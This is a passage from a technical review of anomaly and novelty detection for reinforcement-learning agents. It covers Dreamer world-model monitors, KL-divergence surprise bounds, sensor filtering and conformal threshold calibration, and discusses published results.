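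The detectors had nearly the same average AUROC, at 0.90 for PEDM and nearest neighbours and 0.89 for the recurrent network. The researchers then set each threshold at the 99th percentile of normal scores and checked whether the alarm came in time. To find the latest point at which an alarm could prevent an accident, they replayed every episode that ended in one and stopped the robot one step earlier each time, until the accident no longer happened. On average, the robot had to stop between 10 and 20 steps before the accident, depending on the disturbance.

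| Disturbance | Accidents in 100 episodes | Preventable by stopping | Timely alarms, PEDM | Timely alarms, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box | 52 | 51 | 98% | 83% |
| Heavier box | 30 | 30 | 43% | 10% |
| Sphere | 36 | 32 | 81% | 58% |
| Box near the edge | 12 | 11 | 75% | 92% |
| Sliding box | 68 | 27 | 29% | 18% |

PEDM raised a timely alarm in 65% of cases on average, compared with 52% for nearest neighbours and 55% for the recurrent network. The heavier box shows the benefit of modelling the dynamics, because it looks normal and can be detected only by how it responds to the robot's actions once the gripper lifts it. A box near the edge moves normally but is in an unusual position from the first step, so a detector that compares states finds it sooner.

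By this measure, all three detectors had false-alarm rates above 80%, with PEDM's the lowest at 81%. Most of these alarms were probably triggered by a real change in the environment that did not lead to an accident. A step can be far from anything in the nominal data and still be harmless, and the researchers conclude that such detectors are overly sensitive and not very specific. With the sliding box, stopping the arm could have prevented only 27 of the 68 accidents, so even a perfect detector would have needed a different fallback to prevent the rest.

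## Reusing the agent's own world model: the Dreamer monitors, 2025 and 2026

To use PEDM, engineers must first record the agent in operation and train a separate model on the recordings. Some agents make this step unnecessary because they learn a world model during training. The best known is Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019 and later refined as DreamerV2 and DreamerV3. After training, engineers normally keep the policy and discard the world model, but two research groups have kept the model running as a monitor. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, treat it as a deterministic predictor, while Zollicoffer and colleagues use its probability distributions.

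### How Dreamer predicts

Dreamer's world model is a recurrent state-space model (RSSM). It describes the situation at step $t$ in two parts: a deterministic memory $h_t$, which summarises everything so far, and a random latent state $z_t$, which the model draws from a probability distribution. Each step has four operations:

1. The model updates the memory from the previous memory, latent state and action: $h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1})$.
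2. From the memory alone, it outputs a distribution over the latent state, $p(z_t\mid h_t)$. This is the prior, a guess made before the observation arrives.
3. The observation $x_t$ arrives, and the model outputs a revised distribution, $p(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)$. This is the posterior.
4. From $h_t$ and $z_t$, the model reconstructs the observation and predicts the reward and whether the episode continues.

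The training loss penalises errors in the reconstruction and the predicted reward, and differences between the prior and the posterior. The prior therefore learns to predict what the observation will show. To predict several steps ahead, the model skips the third operation and draws each latent state from the prior. The policy learns mainly from these imagined sequences, so Dreamer needs relatively little real experience.

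The original RSSM used Gaussian latent states (Berger, Frauenknecht et al., 2026, *Biased Dreams*), while DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 use discrete ones. In DreamerV2, the latent state consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each. A discrete variable can give half its probability to each of two outcomes, so unlike a single Gaussian, it can represent the ball that bounces left or right.

Two papers from 2026 build on this design. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses DreamerV3 and two variants, TWISTER and R2I, that replace the recurrent network with newer sequence models. *DreamTest* adapts the RSSM to estimate, without running the real environment, whether a trained agent would fail in a given configuration.

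### What the monitor costs in experience

A trained Dreamer agent already has a prior, a posterior and a decoder, so a monitor that uses them needs no further transitions to learn the dynamics. PEDM, by contrast, needs 50 recorded episodes, and Zollicoffer and colleagues trained RIQN on a million transitions. The Dreamer monitor may still need some normal runs to set a threshold. Engineers would have to train an RSSM first to monitor other types of agent this way, and Berger and colleagues used a million environment steps to train each of theirs.

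The agent's behavior also determines what experience the model learns from. As its policy improves, the agent visits fewer kinds of situation, and the model learns little about the rest. Zollicoffer and colleagues show this effect in MiniGrid, a simulated world of square cells. Their agent always walked from the left side of the map through a door to a goal on the right, so it had no reason to look back at the door from the other side. The researchers disabled the goal and checked whether the monitor flagged the agent's contact with it. The monitor's accuracy was only 0.49, because it also flagged harmless views that the agent had rarely seen. When they trained the agent from both sides of the map, which its task did not require, accuracy rose to 0.91.

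### DreamerV3 as a point predictor

Domberg and Schildbach let a trained DreamerV3 agent imagine the next 16 steps at every moment and compare them with what happens. The anomaly score is the mean absolute error over these steps:

$$e_t=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left|\hat x_{t+i}-x_{t+i}\right|$$

They compute the same error for the reward. The score does not include the spread of the predicted distribution, so this is a deterministic use of a probabilistic model.

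Because of the long horizon, the monitor can complete each score only after 16 real steps. When a fault begins, only the last of the 16 terms in the newest score covers it, and 15 steps later all 16 terms in the newest score do. The score therefore rises gradually unless the fault has a large effect. The predictions also use imagined later actions instead of the agent's real ones. If the robot drifts slightly off the imagined path, the policy will choose different actions, which adds to the error even when the dynamics have not changed.

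The main tests used two simulated tasks with numerical observations, and a 600 g quadcopter that flies around the corners of a one-metre square. Domberg and Schildbach trained the quadcopter's agent in simulation, then ran the experiment both in simulation and on the real quadcopter.

| System | Change | Smoothed error before | Smoothed error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated walker | gravity 50% stronger | up to about 2 | rises with each fall |
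| Simulated robot arm | elbow gear ratio tripled | about 0.4 while holding the ball | about 1.0 |
| Simulated quadcopter | sudden push | below 0.25 | peak above 0.5 |
| Real quadcopter | blow with a broomstick | larger fluctuations than in simulation | clear peak |

The walker soon dropped to its knees and kept falling as it tried to get up. The robot arm was holding a ball at its target position when the gear ratio changed. Its forearm began to swing back and forth, and the largest discrepancy appeared in the elbow's rotational velocity, where the fault was. The quadcopter regained its balance after the blow, and the error returned to its earlier level. In another test with camera images, a push on a simulated lunar lander appeared as a bright spot in the error image.

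These are demonstrations on single runs. Domberg and Schildbach did not set an alarm threshold for any of the tests, and they report no detection rates, false-alarm rates or AUROC values. They say that most changes visibly raised the average error and that they could not distinguish some from noise, but they don't say how many changes were in each group.

The robot arm example shows why a threshold would be hard to choose. The smoothed error peaked at about 1.5 during the first 100 steps, while the arm fetched the ball in normal operation. The fault later raised it only to about 1.0, so any threshold low enough to detect the fault would also trigger an alarm during the normal pick-up. The smooth floor and gravel path posed the same problem. A score that accounted for the expected error in each phase of the task might separate the fault from normal operation.

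Averaging the error over all components of the observation also makes local faults harder to detect. A global change such as stronger gravity causes small errors in many components, while a local fault causes large errors in only a few, which the average dilutes. Domberg and Schildbach suggest monitoring individual components or groups of them. This would make local faults easier to detect, but each additional test would add another chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent components and a false-alarm rate of 1% each, 18% of normal steps would trigger at least one alarm.

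The prediction error did help find mistakes before deployment. When the researchers moved the agent to the real quadcopter, the prediction error quickly revealed flipped coordinate axes and mismatched control outputs. The error in the vertical velocity was permanent, probably because the real quadcopter climbed more slowly than the simulated one.

### Measuring surprise as a change of belief

Zollicoffer and colleagues compare the prior with the posterior. If the observation brings nothing unexpected, the two are similar. If it contradicts the prediction, the posterior moves away from the prior. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over a set of possible values, it is

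$$\mathrm{KL}[P\,\|\,Q]=\sum_z P(z)\,\ln\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose an agent turns a key and the latent state has two values, "door open" and "door closed". The prior gives "open" a probability of 0.9. If the next image shows an open door, the posterior might give it 0.99. The divergence of the posterior from the prior is then

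$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.9}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.1}\approx 0.07$$

If the door has jammed and the posterior gives "open" only 0.01, the divergence is about 2.22, roughly 30 times as large.

This quantity is a form of Bayesian surprise. The original definition, reviewed in *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025), measures how much an observation changes a model's parameters from prior to posterior. Each new observation changes the parameters less as data accumulates, so the surprise can miss rare but important anomalies. A deployed Dreamer agent has fixed parameters, and its prior and posterior describe only the current state, so its surprise does not shrink as data accumulates.

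In a random environment, normal events are surprising too. If the model predicts the ball's two bounces with equal probability and then recognises which one occurred, the divergence is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, every time. If the ball instead sticks to the post, and the posterior is certain of a latent value that the prior gave a probability of 0.001, the divergence is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9, and the anomaly stands out. This works only if the encoder assigns the stuck ball its own latent value. An encoder that has seen only bounces might assign it the value for one of them, and the surprise would remain at 0.69.

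### A limit that the model computes for itself

To turn surprise into an alarm, Zollicoffer and colleagues would normally need a threshold. They regard choosing one as a problem, because it requires some idea of how large future anomalies will be. Their alternative is to run the same model with parts of its input removed. Let $h_0$ be an empty memory. In normal operation, they expect

$$\mathrm{KL}[p(z\mid h,x)\,\|\,p(z\mid h)]\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}[p(z\mid h,x)\,\|\,p(z\mid h_0)]-\mathrm{KL}[p(z\mid h,x)\,\|\,p(z\mid h_0,x)]$$

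where all quantities refer to the same step. The left side is the surprise. On the right, the first term measures how far the full posterior is from a guess with neither memory nor image. The other term measures how far it is from a guess based on the image alone. Their difference is the amount by which the image alone brings the model closer to its final conclusion:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(z\mid h,x)}\left[\ln\frac{p(z\mid h_0,x)}{p(z\mid h_0)}\right]$$

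The monitor raises an alarm if the surprise exceeds this amount. The table shows the rule applied to the door. When the model has neither memory nor image, it gives "open" a probability of 0.5.

| Situation | "Open", memory only | "Open", image only | "Open", both | Surprise | Limit | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door opens | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.61 | no |
| Door jams | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 2.22 | 0.61 | yes |
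| Misleading image | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | −1.39 | yes |

In the last row, the model relies on its memory and ignores an image that contradicts it. The surprise is zero, but the limit is negative because the image alone is worse than no information. The surprise is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative, so a negative limit always triggers an alarm. The rule can therefore detect a corrupted image that has not changed the agent's belief.

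No one has to tune a threshold because the model recalculates the limit at every step in the same units as the surprise. Early in training, the surprise exceeds the limit, so the rule flags everything. As the model learns, the surprise falls and the limit rises above it. Zollicoffer and colleagues found that the limit was above the surprise in the normal versions of their environments, without using any examples of faults.

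The theoretical argument for the inequality assumes a correctly specified model whose prior already matches its posterior, so that the surprise is zero. With a real model, the inequality can fail even in normal operation, and the researchers describe it as a useful approximation. Whether it holds depends on how much the image reveals by itself. If an agent faces a blank wall and its position is stored only in its memory, the image may add almost nothing. The limit is then close to zero, and even a small, normal surprise can exceed it.

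The lack of a threshold also means that an operator who finds the alarms too late cannot accept a few more false alarms to get them earlier. The same limit may not suit DreamerV3, because its training loss stops penalising the divergence between prior and posterior once that divergence falls below 1. Normal surprise may therefore be larger in DreamerV3 than in DreamerV2, the version Zollicoffer and colleagues used.

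### Results against RIQN

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested their monitor with images from MiniGrid, four Atari games and four simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite. They call the changes to these environments novelties because the changes are permanent. In MiniGrid, for example, the door no longer opened or the agent's movements were reversed. In the Atari game Freeway, the cars became invisible, turned black or froze. In the control tasks, the changes were longer limbs, noise in the image, more friction or more damping in the joints.

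The KL bound was compared with RIQN and PP-MARE. RIQN predicts a distribution for each component of the observation without using actions. PP-MARE uses the same DreamerV2 model as the KL bound, but it decodes one image from the prior and one from the posterior and averages the absolute differences between their pixels. Both RIQN and PP-MARE had thresholds tuned for each environment.

The next table shows the mean of the published AUROC values over five changes in MiniGrid, 12 in Atari and 24 in the control tasks. Values reported as "at least 0.99" count as 0.99. The false-alarm rates come from the unchanged environments.

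| Detector | AUROC, MiniGrid | AUROC, Atari | AUROC, control tasks | False alarms, MiniGrid | False alarms, Atari | False alarms, control tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL bound | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.85 | at most 1% | at most 1% | at most 1% |
| PP-MARE | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 3% | about 1% | at most 1% |
| RIQN | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 52% | 31% | 28% |

The KL bound's clearest advantage is its low false-alarm rate, but "at most 1%" could mean a rate close to 1%, which would still be too high for practical use.

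In the Atari games, the KL bound also detected changes sooner, after 9 steps on average, compared with 29 for PP-MARE and 128 for RIQN. In the control tasks, RIQN was slightly faster, at 20 steps against 24 for the KL bound. RIQN's figure is misleading, because a detector that raises alarms constantly will also raise one soon after a fault. Its false-alarm rate reached 68% on the cart-pole task, and a monitor that raised alarms at random on 68% of steps would have an average delay of about half a step.

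The KL bound failed to detect increased damping in the joints of a four-legged robot, where its AUROC was 0.51, no better than chance. RIQN did no better on this fault, but it was clearly stronger on mild image noise, with an AUROC of 0.88 for the walker against 0.57 for the KL bound. A high AUROC did not always lead to an early alarm. When gravity grew stronger in the game SeaQuest, the KL bound had an AUROC of 0.95 but took 46 steps to raise an alarm. The AUROC is calculated from the surprise alone, so the surprise separated normal and changed steps well in this game, and the automatic alarm limit was probably too high.

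RIQN was at a disadvantage in these tests because it needs a network and a running total for each component of the observation, and images have far more components than the numerical observations in its own benchmark. Its average AUROC on changed dynamics was higher on that benchmark, so its 0.65 on Atari reflects its difficulty with images more than a weakness in predicting distributions. The KL bound was also about 500 times faster than RIQN in Atari and 1,300 times faster in the control tasks.

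PP-MARE is a fairer comparison because it uses the same trained model. The KL bound outperforms it, which suggests that comparing latent distributions works better than comparing predicted images. This result does not show how much of the gain comes from using distributions, because the KL bound also compares latent states instead of pixels. A moving leaf can change many pixels without affecting the task, while a small missing object changes only a few. Comparing only the mean latent states of the prior and posterior would show how much the spread contributes, but the paper does not include this test.

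The evaluation also doesn't compare scores from normal and anomalous episodes at the same time step. Dreamer's scores are high in the first few steps of a normal episode because its memory starts empty. In the control tasks, changes to the body and to friction began at the first step, so these high early scores may have helped the monitor detect some of them immediately. They cannot explain all the results, since the monitor took about 50 steps to detect a heavier pole on the cart.

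Other world models gave mixed results on Freeway. A model based on a transformer, a network that processes the whole sequence at once, had AUROC values between 0.68 and 0.88 with an adapted KL bound, compared with about 0.99 for DreamerV2. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, has no latent prior and posterior to compare, so it was tested with PP-MARE instead and scored about 0.98.

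### Is the policy unreliable wherever the model errs?

Domberg and Schildbach assume that the policy is unreliable wherever the world model errs. This assumption is better supported for Dreamer than for a separately trained monitor, because Dreamer's policy learns inside the world model. There is no reason to expect a policy trained only under normal gravity to work well under different gravity. The walker results are consistent with this, since prediction error and falls increased together.

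The quadcopter's world model could not predict the broomstick, but the policy quickly corrected the disturbance. A policy that reacts to each new observation can recover from events the model did not predict, as long as it can handle the resulting state. The Cartpole results also suggest this, since the policy lost only 2% of its reward under the severe faults that PEDM detected.

The opposite case, in which the policy fails but the monitor's score hardly rises, is more dangerous. In their follow-up paper, *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), Domberg and Schildbach put socks on the rear wheels of a model car to reduce their grip. The car sometimes spun out of control in corners, and its reward fell by about 20%, but the average observation error hardly rose. Only the error in predicting the car's angular velocity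 peaked clearly where the policy failed, and averaging it with the other errors hid the peak.

Zollicoffer and colleagues also examined whether the policy's own uncertainty rises with the model's surprise. They measured the policy's entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many actions and low when it is concentrated on one. The relationship was weak throughout training, for both flagged and unflagged steps. A policy can therefore strongly favor one action even when the model's surprise is high. This is a good reason to have a separate monitor, but it does not test the assumption itself, because the favored action may be right or wrong. A direct test would have to relate the anomaly score to later reward losses or accidents across many different faults.

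Domberg and Schildbach warn against treating the prediction error as a direct measure of safety and recommend adding knowledge of the task. For a car, a sideways error might deserve more weight than an error along the road, which the driver can correct more easily.

### The uncertainty that a single model leaves out

The prior's spread represents outcomes that the model cannot determine from its memory. Some are random, such as the direction of a bounce, and others depend on things the agent has not yet seen, such as an object behind a door. Most of this spread corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty, although the part due to hidden objects would shrink with a better view.

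Even this part may be inaccurate. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports that the RSSM's predicted distribution was not a calibrated estimate of the randomness in the dynamics. The RSSM is trained to make its latent states useful for reconstructing observations and predicting the next state, and this objective does not require their spread to match the real noise.

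A single Dreamer model has no measure of epistemic uncertainty. In an unfamiliar situation, its prior can be narrow and wrong, and the monitor can detect this only after the observation arrives. Researchers who need this measure add an ensemble that predicts the latent states, as *SENSEI* (2025) does to guide exploration.

Berger and colleagues followed long imagined sequences of 50 steps on simulated control tasks and found that the RSSM tended to pull them back to familiar regions of the latent space. When an ordinary probabilistic ensemble started from unfamiliar states, it became unstable and its members increasingly disagreed. With the RSSM, disagreement in an added ensemble shrank even though the imagined movement no longer matched the real one. The researchers call their analysis of this pull qualitative, so its strength in other systems is unknown.

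The model's pull toward familiar states may help a monitor that compares predictions with real observations. If a damaged robot keeps limping while its model predicts a return to normal walking, the residual grows. The pull is harmful when the agent relies on imagined states without checking them, because the predictions look familiar even when they are wrong.

### Prediction errors that trigger retraining

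*Self-adapting Robotic Agents* uses the monitor to start further training. DreamerV3 predicts 15 steps ahead, and the monitor keeps a rolling mean and standard deviation of the observation and reward errors. If either error moves more than three standard deviations from its mean, the agent resumes its normal training on data collected after the change. Training ends when the errors, the reward and several internal losses have stabilized.

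| System | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated walker | gear ratio of one random joint halved | most measures near normal within 10,000 steps |
| Simulated four-legged robot ANYmal | one hind leg limited to a third of its speed | stable walking after about 5,000 steps |
| Model car at 1:10 scale | transfer from simulation to reality | stable driving after about 10,000 steps, full reward after about 40,000 |
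| The same car | socks on the rear wheels | about 10,000 steps, with slower driving |

The walker results average ten runs and the ANYmal results nine. The paper shows one ANYmal run in which training never stabilized and the system eventually ended the attempt. For the car, 10,000 steps took about 8 minutes. It drove jerkily at first and crashed, which is acceptable for a small model car but not for a full-size vehicle. Domberg and Schildbach call this unsafe exploration a critical concern.

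They report no rate of unnecessary retraining. If the errors were independent and Gaussian, 0.27% of normal steps would lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. At the car's 20 steps a second, that is about 190 triggers an hour for each of the two errors. Real errors are correlated from step to step, so there may be far fewer separate triggers, but their number needs to be measured. A rolling mean also adapts to slow changes, so gradual wear in a part might never trigger an alarm.

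Successful retraining can hide damage from the monitor. Once the model has learned to predict the movement of a damaged leg, the damage counts as normal operation and the error falls, so the error no longer indicates that the leg needs repair. Operators would have to record what triggered the retraining or run an unchanged copy of the original model alongside the new one.

### Surprise as a filter for corrupted inputs

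A robot with several sensors may be able to continue safely if it ignores the faulty ones. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025; published at CVPR 2026) uses DreamerV3's surprise to choose which sensors to trust. In tests with added noise, surprise grew with the strength of the corruption. At each step, the method looks for the subset of sensors whose posterior is closest to the prior and gives the policy the latent state from that subset. Testing every subset of $n$ sensors would take $2^n$ evaluations, so the method uses a faster search that gave similar results.

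The researchers randomly removed sensors during the agent's training, because a missing sensor would otherwise register as surprise in a model that had always received all of them. With this change, the monitor needs no separate recordings, but engineers cannot simply add it to a Dreamer agent they have already trained.

They tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator, with up to five failed sensors, and on navigation tasks in Safety Gymnasium, with at least one sensor always intact. The faults included noise, glare, random changes in brightness and delayed images. The agent with the filter generally kept more of its reward than an ordinary DreamerV3 agent or one that had trained with missing sensors but could not choose which sensors to use. Delayed images reduced every agent's performance. A delayed image looks normal and fits a state from a few steps earlier, so it is harder to identify by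 surprise than glare is.

Choosing the least surprising inputs carries a serious risk that the filter will discard real but unexpected events. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road and only one of five cameras can see them. That camera produces the largest surprise, so the filter may exclude it just as it would a broken one. Removing informative sensors also tends to lower the surprise, because a posterior that receives little new information stays close to the prior. Engineers can mark some sensors as required, which limits the problem but also forces the agent to use those sensors even when they fail. The experiments measured reward under sensor corruption and did not test whether the filter discards real but unexpected events.

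For an agent with only one camera, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues instead score each image by the model's error in reconstructing it with an empty memory. The monitor rejects the image if this error is still more than five standard deviations above its normal average after an attempt to remove the noise. The policy then acts on the model's predicted state until a usable image arrives. On a four-lane road in CARLA, this method kept the reward higher than the alternatives did under every type of corruption tested. The share of corrupted images mattered more than the strength of the corruption, as expected if predictions become less accurate the longer the agent goes without a usable image.

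The same approach improved Cosmos Predict 2.5, a large video model that does not use Dreamer's architecture. With 75% of the input frames corrupted, the average quality score of its generated videos rose from 0.755 to 0.810. The score measures how the videos look, not whether a robot could act safely on them.

While the agent rejects its camera images, it depends entirely on imagined states. Berger and colleagues found that the RSSM drifts towards familiar regions in this situation, so a car could keep predicting an empty road after the traffic has changed. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues suggest that the policy respond conservatively to rejected images, for example by pulling over. Limiting the number of steps without a real image would be a simple additional safeguard.

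## Alarm thresholds with a guarantee: conformal calibration, 2025

The threshold rules that Haider and colleagues tried for PEDM do not let an operator choose a false-alarm rate in advance, and the KL bound of Zollicoffer and colleagues has no threshold to adjust. Conformal prediction lets the operator choose the rate, then sets the threshold using held-out nominal data. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) combined conformal prediction with a learned transition model in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*. They claim a guaranteed detection rate, but the method can guarantee only the false-alarm rate.

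### Anomalies as shifts in transition probability

Prashant and colleagues call a transition anomalous if its probability in deployment differs from its probability during training. Their definition covers two cases. In environment-based anomalies, the transition function has changed, for example because gravity is stronger. In state-based anomalies, the environment is the same, but the agent has reached a state it rarely visited in training or one where the outcome is highly random.

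To include random states, they compare the outcome $s_{t+1}$ with the average outcome under the training transitions $T_t$. A transition is anomalous if

$$\mathbb{P}\left(\mathbb{E}_{T_t}[s]\neq s_{t+1}\right)>\delta$$

where $\delta$ is a tolerance. Taken literally, this condition has the same weakness as a deterministic predictor. For the ball that bounces to $-1$ or $+1$, the average is 0, so both normal bounces count as anomalies and the stuck ball does not. The detector itself avoids this problem, because it measures how well a network can reconstruct the transition.

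The network is a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which has two parts. The encoder receives the next state, together with the current state as a label, and compresses the next state into a Gaussian distribution over a latent code $z$. The decoder receives a sample of $z$ and the same label, and it reconstructs the next state. The standard loss is

$$L=\lVert s_{t+1}-\hat s_{t+1}\rVert^2+\mathrm{KL}\left[q(z\mid s_{t+1},s_t)\,\|\,p(z)\right]$$

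The second term pulls the code towards a fixed Gaussian $p(z)$, which limits how much information about the next state the code can carry. The decoder fills in the rest from what it has learned about transitions out of $s_t$. It does this well for transitions common in training and badly for rare ones, so the reconstruction error can serve as an anomaly score.

Unlike the world models in the earlier cases, a CVAE takes the next state as input and reconstructs it. This helps when several outcomes are possible, because the code can record whether the ball went left or right, and both bounces then have a small error. But a code with too much capacity can let the decoder copy anomalous states as well. The CVAE also doesn't receive the action, so engineers who retrain the policy would have to retrain the detector too, as with RIQN.

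### The arithmetic of a conformal threshold

Suppose the engineers hold back $n$ nominal episodes from training and compute one anomaly score for each, such as the highest score in the episode. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$, they sort the scores and use the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, where

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. The monitor raises an alarm if a new episode's score exceeds this threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the proof, which rests on symmetry. If the new episode is also nominal, it is one of $n+1$ interchangeable episodes, and its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$. It exceeds the threshold only if its rank is above $k$. Ignoring ties, the probability of that is

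$$\frac{n+1-k}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

With 19 episodes and a target of 5%, $k$ is 19, so the threshold is the highest score and the false-alarm rate is 1 in 20. With 18 episodes, $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ is 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 scores. Only an infinite threshold would meet the target, and the monitor would then never raise an alarm. A target of 1% needs at least 99 episodes for the same reason.

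| Nominal episodes | Target | Threshold | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5% | none | no alarms at all |
| 19 | 5% | highest score | 5.0% |
| 50 | 5% | 49th smallest | 3.9% |
| 99 | 5% | 95th smallest | 5.0% |
| 99 | 1% | highest score | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 991st smallest | 1.0% |

The "+1" matters when there are few episodes. With 20 episodes and a target of 5%, the uncorrected 95th percentile is the 19th smallest score, which gives a false-alarm rate of 2 in 21, or 9.5%. The corrected rule uses the 20th smallest score and gives 4.8%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a monitor for robot failures, uses the uncorrected quantile and therefore describes its error level as approximate.

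These episodes are in addition to those used for training. On HalfCheetah, 99 episodes contain 99,000 steps, more than twice the 45,000 used to train PEDM's networks.

The bound also holds on average over the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected. With 19 episodes, the real false-alarm rate exceeds 10% if all 19 scores fall in the lower 90% of the distribution, which has a probability of $0.9^{19}$, or about 14%. With 99 episodes and the same 5% target, the probability of a real rate above 10% drops to about 2.5%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration points for most purposes.

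Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that a guarantee that holds on average across data sets may not hold for the one data set a company has. They construct stricter thresholds that keep the false-alarm rate within its limit for a chosen share of data sets, but these thresholds detect fewer anomalies. Under the highest-score rule, 45 episodes are enough for the engineers to be 90% sure that the real false-alarm rate is at most 5%, because $0.95^{45}$ is just under 0.1. For a rate of 1%, they need 230 episodes.

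Using the same calibration set for many robots causes a further problem when operators combine weak evidence from the whole fleet. They might do this with Fisher's test, which adds up the logarithms of the individual p-values. An unlucky calibration set distorts all of these p-values in the same direction. Bates and colleagues calculate that a fleet-wide test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of about 20% when there are three times as many new episodes as calibration episodes and both numbers are large.

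### What the published guarantee covers

Prashant and colleagues train $N$ CVAEs from different random starting weights and run the agent for $M$ steps in the training environment. They sort the $M\times N$ reconstruction errors in ascending order and take the error at position $\lfloor\delta MN\rfloor$ as the threshold. In deployment, the detector computes $N$ errors per step and raises an alarm if none is below the threshold. According to the paper, this guarantees that the detector catches at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of anomalous transitions (the true-positive rate).

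The procedure uses no anomalous data, so it can establish only how often normal errors exceed the threshold, not how large the errors on anomalous transitions will be. With one network and $\delta=0.05$, 95% of normal errors exceed the threshold, so the false-alarm rate is 95%. The detection rate is then at least 95% if anomalous errors tend to be no smaller than normal ones, but a monitor that raised alarms at random on 95% of steps would provide the same guarantee.

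Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate. They use the ensemble to lower the false-alarm rate, raising an alarm only when every network's error is above the threshold. With five networks and $\delta=0.05$, the false-alarm rate is between 75% and 95%, depending on how strongly the errors are correlated. The lower end is 100% minus 5% for each network. The stricter condition also makes faults harder to detect, so the guaranteed detection rate falls from 95% to 75%.

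The same procedure becomes useful with a threshold near the top of the normal errors. With $\delta=0.95$, at most about 5% of normal steps set off an alarm, if the calibration steps and the new steps are interchangeable. The confusion may have come from the paper's general description of conformal prediction, which accepts scores above the $\delta$-quantile. That rule suits a score that is high for normal data, but reconstruction errors are low for normal data.

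A guarantee on detection would need examples of the fault. If engineers recorded 19 independent episodes with a jammed motor and set the threshold just below their lowest score, the monitor would catch, on average, at least 95% of new episodes with the same fault. This guarantee would not cover other faults or limit the false-alarm rate.

### Results on four simulated tasks

The experiments used a lunar lander, a four-legged Ant, a pendulum and a pole on a cart. For each task, Prashant and colleagues ran an ensemble of five CVAEs on 1,000 unchanged episodes, 500 with randomly disturbed actions and 500 with random physical parameters. For example, the pendulum's gravity, normally 10, could range from 0.1 to 50. They compared their detector with PEDM and with DEXTER, a detector that Nasvytis and colleagues built from features of the recent time series. The table shows the AUROC.

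| Task | CVAE, changed parameters | PEDM, changed parameters | DEXTER, changed parameters | CVAE, disturbed actions | PEDM, disturbed actions | DEXTER, disturbed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Ant | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Pendulum | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Pole on a cart | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

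When parameters are changed, the CVAE detector averages 0.75, compared with 0.71 for PEDM and 0.58 for DEXTER. When actions are disturbed, DEXTER does better than the CVAE detector on three of the four tasks and averages 0.79, compared with 0.78. The CVAE detector's lead over PEDM is substantial only on the lander and, for changed parameters, on the pole and cart. All the values are modest, probably in part because the random parameters could be close to the normal ones, leaving little to detect.

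The CVAE detector also had to separate familiar, predictable states from rare and highly random ones in the unchanged environment, where its AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.94. The paper averages these figures into the detector's overall score but bases the overall scores for PEDM and DEXTER on the changed environments alone, so the overall scores are not comparable.

None of these results tests the guarantee, because the paper reports neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate at a chosen $\delta$. It mentions that training the CVAEs on pairs of states two steps apart made detection more accurate but slower.

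### Calibration of the model's probabilities

Engineers call choosing a threshold from held-out data "calibration", but for probabilistic predictors the word means that the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) defines this second sense for continuous outcomes using the model's quantiles. If $F_t$ is the predicted cumulative distribution at step $t$, the real outcome should fall below the $p$-quantile of $F_t$ in a fraction $p$ of cases, for every $p$ between 0 and 1.

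A reliability curve checks this on data that the model has not seen. For each stated probability $p_j$, the engineer counts how often the outcome fell below the corresponding quantile:

$$\hat p_j=\frac{1}{N}\,\bigl|\{t:F_t(y_t)\le p_j\}\bigr|$$

Plotting $\hat p_j$ against $p_j$ gives a diagonal line for a calibrated model. If a model predicts a Gaussian with the right mean but half the true standard deviation, its 90% quantile is too close to the mean, and only 74% of outcomes lie below it.

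| Stated probability | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 26% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 74% |

The sum of the squared gaps, $\sum_j(\hat p_j-p_j)^2$, condenses the curve into one number, which is about 0.07 here and 0 for perfect calibration.

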